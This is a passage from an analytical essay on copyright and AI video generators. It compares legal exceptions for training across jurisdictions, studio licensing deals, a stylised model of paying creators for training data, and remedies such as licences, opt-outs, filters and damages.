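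Szpunar concluded that the EU's mining exception passes all three parts, even when it covers AI training. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the law professor Schrepel (2026) lists Szpunar's claims about markets. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licence revenue. But he thinks that negotiating individual licences would be very expensive, and that copyright doesn't protect anyone from competition as such.

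This is similar to Judge Alsup's position in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, except that EU copyright owners can opt out and so can still demand a fee from any developer that wants their work.

The argument about the cost of licensing is weaker for films than for news articles or web pictures. A developer might need millions of permissions for the photographs in a web collection, but a studio can often license hundreds of films in one contract. If such contracts became common, a studio could argue that selling training licences was part of a film's normal exploitation. Szpunar's own premises would give that argument some support.

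Schrepel criticizes the evidence behind those premises. He counts 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of which cite no source. Only one cites a figure, a disputed statistic about searches that end without a click, and none cites a measurement of how often AI answers replace articles. The opinion is therefore useful for understanding EU law but offers almost no evidence about whether AI takes sales from professionals.

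The Japanese panel addressed dilution more directly. Most of its members thought that a flood of AI works in a similar style wouldn't by itself count as unreasonable prejudice, because copyright doesn't protect style. Some thought the exception might not apply if AI works replaced the demand for a particular creator's work. That minority view is fairly close to Judge Chhabria's, but narrower because it concerns individual creators.

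In Singapore, a developer that meets the conditions of the copyright exception for data analysis doesn't have to pass a separate test of market harm. Market harm also matters little to liability in Britain, because commercial training has no special exception there. An owner whose work a developer copied in Britain can sue without showing that anyone bought an AI picture instead, though market losses would affect the damages.

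No court in these countries appears to have held that unlicensed training is illegal because original AI works compete with human ones. American law is unsettled, but it is probably the most promising of these systems for a film-maker who loses an audience to such works.

### Have permissive rules attracted developers?

Governments often hear that strict copyright rules will drive AI companies abroad. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, makes this argument. In its central scenario, the EU's opt-out system preserves €942 billion of potential extra output by 2035 compared with a system requiring developers to get permission first. A completely free exception would add another €258 billion.

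These projections assume that requiring permission would substantially slow AI development. If developers could buy licences quickly and cheaply, the gap between the two systems would be much smaller. Biga also considers all kinds of AI and only the training stage, so the brief can't show how many video generator companies would move, or how much income film-makers would lose to the generators' output.

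Legal scholars who don't share Meta's stake in the outcome have raised a similar concern. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) urges the Court of Justice to be cautious in *Like Company*. It warns that a rash ruling could leave Europe dependent on AI licensed from foreign multinationals, which is a reasonable worry but still a prediction.

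The location of the best video generators gives the prediction little support so far. Japan has had its exception since 2019 and Singapore since 2021, but the highest-rated models come from Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou, whose home countries have no settled rule on training. Another leading model, FLUX 3 Max, comes from the German company Black Forest Labs.

I wouldn't conclude from this that copyright rules have no effect. The leading companies have money and computing power, and the first three also have enormous video platforms, so they might have succeeded under almost any rules. Japan might have even fewer developers without its exception. Companies also don't always train their models where they are based. Stability AI trained outside Britain, perhaps to avoid British law or perhaps because it found the computers it needed elsewhere.

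A better study would record where companies trained each model and use difference-in-differences to compare countries that introduced a copyright exception with similar countries that didn't. Even then, the small number of leading developers would make the estimate imprecise. Studying smaller companies would probably be more informative, because they depend more on being able to copy other people's work.

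There is equally little evidence that permissive rules have hurt local producers. Japanese illustrators on Pixiv lost attention after NovelAI's generator appeared, but NovelAI's developer is American. If the company trained the model in the United States, a Japanese ban on unlicensed training would not have prevented this competition.

To protect its artists from competition, a country would have to restrict what people can use or sell there, not only what developers copy there. The EU's AI Act is a modest step in this direction. But even a complete EU ban on unlicensed generators wouldn't keep out films and series made with them elsewhere. A Chinese company could generate a microdrama in Shanghai and sell it to viewers in Paris, and French producers would have to compete with it unless it copied protected expression.

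## What would change if developers had to license film and television?

A licensing rule would bring money to studios and other owners of footage, but it probably wouldn't save much of the work that professionals are losing to generators. One start-up has already built a usable video generator from footage it says it owned or licensed, and studios used it for the generic shots that are easiest to replace. Licensing might delay the most capable models longer, though nobody outside the leading companies can tell how much longer.

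### Can a developer manage without unlicensed footage?

Moonvalley, a Toronto start-up, said it had trained its model, Marey, only on data that it owned or licensed. Its chief executive, Naeem Talukdar, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the industry had assumed "it can't be done", and that developers' fair use arguments grew out of this assumption. Some of Marey's training data may have come from Moonvalley's partner Asteria, an AI film studio that owns a large documentary library, according to ETCentric's *Moonvalley and Asteria Unveil Cinematic GenVid Model Marey* (2025). No independent audit appears to have checked Moonvalley's claim.

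Marey went on general sale in July 2025. *Moonvalley launches first fully licensed AI model for filmmakers* (MacAndrew, 2025) reports that it made clips of up to five seconds. Google's Veo 3, released two months earlier, made eight-second clips with sound. Clip length is a crude measure of quality, but no public test seems to have compared the two models directly.

Studios used Marey for background footage and B-roll, the cutaway shots that editors place between the main ones, according to The Logic's *Moonvalley AI reckons Hollywood will actually like its new model*. Stock libraries sell the same kind of shot, so a licensed model like Marey can take their customers without matching the best unlicensed model.

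Reka, another AI start-up, bought Moonvalley in exchange for shares after Moonvalley had raised $154 million, according to DigitalToday, which cites The Information. In June 2026 Reka announced that the combined team would work on AI for robots and other physical machines, and didn't mention Marey. The Information blamed the struggles of such start-ups on the cost of developing models, the difficulty of getting enough computing power, and copyright problems. The first two would have hurt Moonvalley whatever it trained on, but a clean dataset evidently wasn't enough of a selling point to make up for them.

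Adobe is much larger and makes a similar claim. It says it trained its own Firefly models on licensed stock material and public domain works, and it offers some business customers legal protection if someone sues over an output. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the pictures used to train the first Firefly image model were AI-generated, some with Midjourney. Adobe had licensed those pictures from contributors to its stock site, but Midjourney had been trained on unlicensed work. Adobe's Firefly app now also offers other companies' models, so its popularity doesn't show how many customers want licensed-only AI.

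A studio that tries to train a model on its own films may not have enough material. In September 2024, Runway agreed to build a model from Lionsgate's library for the studio's own use (Meyer, 2024, *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*). A year later, an unnamed source told TheWrap that "the Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model" and that even Disney's was too small, according to PetaPixel's *Movie Studio Lionsgate is Struggling to Make AI-Generated Films With Runway* (2025).

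A rough calculation suggests this is too pessimistic for a modest model. Lionsgate has more than 20,000 titles. If they average an hour each, they contain 14.4 million five-second clips, compared with the 20 million scenes Kandinsky Lab took for its current video generator. The Decoder's *Even Disney reportedly lacks enough data* takes the source's remark to be about top-tier models, which is more plausible. Lack of variety may be a bigger problem than lack of footage. A film library has many shots of people talking in rooms but perhaps very few of a dog shaking itself dry. Gizmodo makes a similar point about lighting effects, which a model can reproduce only if it has been trained on enough examples.

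A developer that had to license everything could buy from many studios, broadcasters and stock libraries, and film whatever was still missing. The fees would raise its prices, but perhaps not enough to matter to customers. If they doubled Google's price from $4.20 to $8.40 a minute, a film-maker who uses one of every twenty clips generated would pay about $15,000 for ninety minutes of footage instead of $7,600. That is still far less than a film crew costs.

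A licensing rule would therefore affect competition mainly by delaying new models, or by making them worse if important copyright owners refused to license their work. It would also favour companies like Google and ByteDance, which can afford expensive licences and may be able to train on videos from their own platforms. Professionals might then compete with fewer generators, run by richer companies.

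### What have owners sold, and for how much?

Film companies have been discussing licences with AI developers since at least 2024. That May, Alphabet and Meta were offering millions of dollars for partnerships, according to The Star's *Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024). Warner Bros. Discovery was willing to license some programmes for training, while Disney and Netflix were not. By October, Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery were talking to OpenAI about licensing footage, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

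Studios can sell two different permissions. One lets a developer train on films, so that its model learns how faces move or how an editor cuts a chase. The other lets users generate particular characters. A studio could sell the first and require a filter that blocks Spider-Man, or sell the second with a few hundred approved pictures of him and not allow training on its films. The best-known agreements combine these permissions in different ways.

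| Agreement | Training on the owner's work | Generating its characters |
|---|---|---|
| Lionsgate and Runway, 2024 | Yes | For Lionsgate's own productions |
| Disney and OpenAI, 2025 | Not mentioned in the announcement | By the public, with over 200 characters |
| Studios' trade association and ByteDance, 2026 | None announced | No, ByteDance agreed to safeguards |
| Disney and Adobe, 2026 | Yes | For Disney's own projects |

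Disney's agreement with OpenAI, announced in December 2025, was supposed to last three years. Disney said fans would be able to make short Sora videos with its characters, and that it would show a selection on Disney+. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* describes the agreement as permission to train Sora, with OpenAI paying an undisclosed rate for the characters.

Disney's announcement covers only the use of characters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Disney was to receive stock warrants (rights to buy OpenAI shares) and no cash fee. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

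Disney's deal with OpenAI collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora. That was three months after the announcement (Gizmodo, *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere*, 2026). The most famous licence in this market is therefore weak evidence of what a studio's characters are worth, and even weaker evidence of the price of training on its films.

Lionsgate and Runway are still working together, despite a difficult first year. TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* lists the limits of Runway's model, copyright concerns over the studio's own library, and actors' rights among the problems. Runway (2026) announced in June that Lionsgate had taken a stake in the company and that the two would develop new projects, starting with a series of short episodes based partly on existing Lionsgate stories. Lionsgate didn't pay cash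 for the stake, according to IIPLA, and the companies didn't disclose the terms.

In November 2026, Disney and its newest partner, Adobe, agreed to build AI models tailored to Disney's properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). Adobe will train the models on characters' attributes, environments and visual styles (Sugue, 2026, *Adobe & Disney strike multi-year AI creative alliance*), and Disney will use Adobe's tools in work that extends to theme parks and cruise ships. The arrangement could save Disney money on concept art, but because Disney is the customer, it isn't evidence of what an outside developer would pay for Disney's films.

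The most specific price comes from MediaPost, which reported in September 2026, citing the Los Angeles Times, that Google could pay a studio like Disney around $40 million for the right to generate content from a single character. A deal for many characters could cost billions, but the big studios hadn't agreed to anything. For comparison, The Star reported that News Corp's 2024 agreement to let OpenAI use its journalism could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

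Owners of less famous footage have found buyers too. CuriosityStream, a documentary streaming service, nearly lost its Nasdaq listing after its revenue fell 27% in 2023. It has since revived by licensing videos to AI developers, according to The Information's *A Video Subscription Site Gets a New Life From Licensing Videos*. Runway signed a data agreement with the picture library Getty Images in December 2023, according to Innovation Leader.

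Sellers of generic footage have a weak bargaining position. If ten libraries all have good shots of city skylines, a developer may need only two of them. Those two get a fee, while the other eight get nothing and still have to compete with the developer's generator. Each library therefore has a reason to sell before its rivals do, even if all ten would be better off if none of them sold. Disney doesn't have this problem with Elsa, because no other company can license the character.

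### How paying creators could reduce their sales

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* models a website that sells human-made work alongside a generator trained on that work, as some stock photo sites do. It has a stronger creator, a weaker creator and many customers. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the weaker creator at 0 and the stronger one at 1. A customer at point *x* gets these benefits:

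- From the weaker creator: *q_L* − *P* − *x*
- From the stronger creator: *q_H* − *P* − (1 − *x*)
- From the generator: *q_AI* − *P_AI*

Here *q* is quality, *P* is the site's single price for human work, and *P_AI* is its price for AI work. Customers like a creator's work less the further it is from their taste. They can prompt the generator to match their taste exactly, so the formula for AI work has no distance term. The generator's quality is a base level plus the average quality of the two creators, if both supply training data.

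The site sets both prices first. Creators then decide whether to stay at a fixed cost, and customers choose last. If a creator leaves, the site loses her training data.

Under one rule, the site trains on the work of every creator who stays, and the site keeps all the AI revenue. Under the other, creators can opt out of training, and those who don't split a share of the AI revenue equally. Creators get the same percentage of their own sales under both rules.

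The table applies the equations to one of the paper's examples, in which the creators' qualities are 0.7 and 0.4, their revenue share is 30%, and the generator's base quality is zero. I assumed 1,000 customers and counted one unit of value as $100.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI work | | $55.00 | $55.00 |
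| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |

Without payment for training data, the weaker creator stays only if her sales cover her costs of $516. To keep her work available for training, the site holds the price of human work low enough for her to find 49 customers. If creators are paid, her share of the AI revenue covers her costs even if she sells nothing. The site can then raise the price of human work to move customers to the generator, where it earns more per sale.

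Both creators end up with more money but fewer customers, even though the generator is no better or cheaper than before. Customers are worse off, because the total difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay falls from about $6,200 to under $300. The site's profit also falls, from $42,900 to $38,900, so in this example it would pay creators only if the law required it. If creators had higher costs, the site might prefer to pay them, because keeping them through sales would be more expensive.

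The result fails when the generator is hard to use. In this example, the weaker creator starts selling again once the effort of prompting costs a customer more than about $36. It could easily cost that much for a scene that takes forty attempts, but not for a simple skyline. The result can also fail if the site pays creators according to how much their work improves the generator, because a creator who contributes little may no longer cover her costs. And if the site could keep using her work after she left, it would have less reason to protect her sales, with or without payment.

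This last exception matters for film because ByteDance can keep using an AI model it has already trained even if a studio closes, and it doesn't set the price of cinema tickets. The economic model fits a stock footage site much better than it fits Hollywood, so it gives no reason to expect that a licence fee would make people watch fewer Disney films.

### Comparing the remedies

Licensing is only one way to respond to unlicensed training. The main options differ in who gets paid and which kind of competition they reduce.

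| Remedy | Who gets money | Effect on copied characters | Effect on generic competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | Mostly owners of large or distinctive collections | Depends on the contract | Small if enough owners sell |
| Collective or compulsory licences | Owners of all sizes | Little, if they cover only training | Small |
| Opt-outs | Nobody, unless the developer then buys a licence | Some | Small unless most owners opt out |
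| Output filters | Nobody | Large if they work | Almost none |
| Damages and settlements | Owners who sue or join a class | Some, through deterrence | Usually small |

Individual licensing gives copyright owners the most control, because they can refuse or set conditions, but it is impractical for a photographer with only twelve pictures to sell.

A collective licence deals with this by letting one organisation sell permission on behalf of many owners. A compulsory licence, such as the one India has proposed, also removes the owners' right to refuse. Suppose developers pay $200 million into a fund that covers 100 million clips. If the fund pays the same amount for every clip, each earns $2, and a camera operator with 3,000 clips gets $6,000. Paying by each clip's value to the model sounds fairer, but developers can't measure that value by retraining a large model without each clip in turn.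 The choice of payment method also moves a lot of money between creators. In the example above, it would cut the weaker creator's income from $7,631 to $5,550.

Opt-outs, such as those in EU law, help an owner get paid only if the developer needs that owner's work. Disney might use an opt-out to negotiate a license, but most photographers could not.

Studios have obtained filters more quickly than any other remedy. *MPA, ByteDance Reach AI Copyright Protection Deal* (Winslow, 2026) reports that ByteDance promised them safeguards through a memorandum of understanding. Filters protect the market for licensed characters, which may be worth far more to Disney than training fees.

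Damages are hard to predict. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to roughly $3,000 a book. At that rate, a library of 20,000 films and shows would bring in a one-time $60 million, but at the American maximum of $150,000 a work, it would bring in $3 billion. The risk of the larger figure gives developers a reason to buy licences in advance. But owners usually collect damages after the model is on sale, and the developer can often keep selling it. A court could order a developer to destroy an infringing model, which would remove a competitor until the developer trained a replacement.

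### Who would get the money?

American studios usually own the copyright in their films, because writers, directors and crew sign their rights over or work as employees. A training fee would therefore go to the studio first, and contracts would determine how much of it anyone else received.

Actors have some bargaining power because studios often need their consent to use their faces and voices. Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, has suggested using AI to turn a film into anime. He told Vulture that he would have to pay the actors and others with rights in the film before selling the anime version, according to Gizmodo. PetaPixel describes actors' pay for AI clips as a legal grey area. Disney avoided much of this problem in its agreement with OpenAI by offering only animated, masked and creature characters, without any performer's likeness or voice, so fans would have been able to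 generate an illustrated Iron Man but not Robert Downey Jr.'s likeness.

Effects artists and camera crews rarely have a right to a share of licensing fees. Suppose a studio licenses its library for $50 million and its contracts give 10% to actors, writers and directors. The studio keeps $45 million, and the effects artists who worked on the films get nothing, even though they are among the people most likely to lose work to the resulting model. Copyright law wouldn't give them a share, but their unions could bargain for one.

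Stock photographers and camera operators are in a better position, because many of them keep their copyright and sell through a library that pays them a percentage. Shutterstock already has a fund that pays contributors for training data. These payments at least reach people whose sales are at risk, but a photographer starting out today would face the same competition with no old pictures to license.
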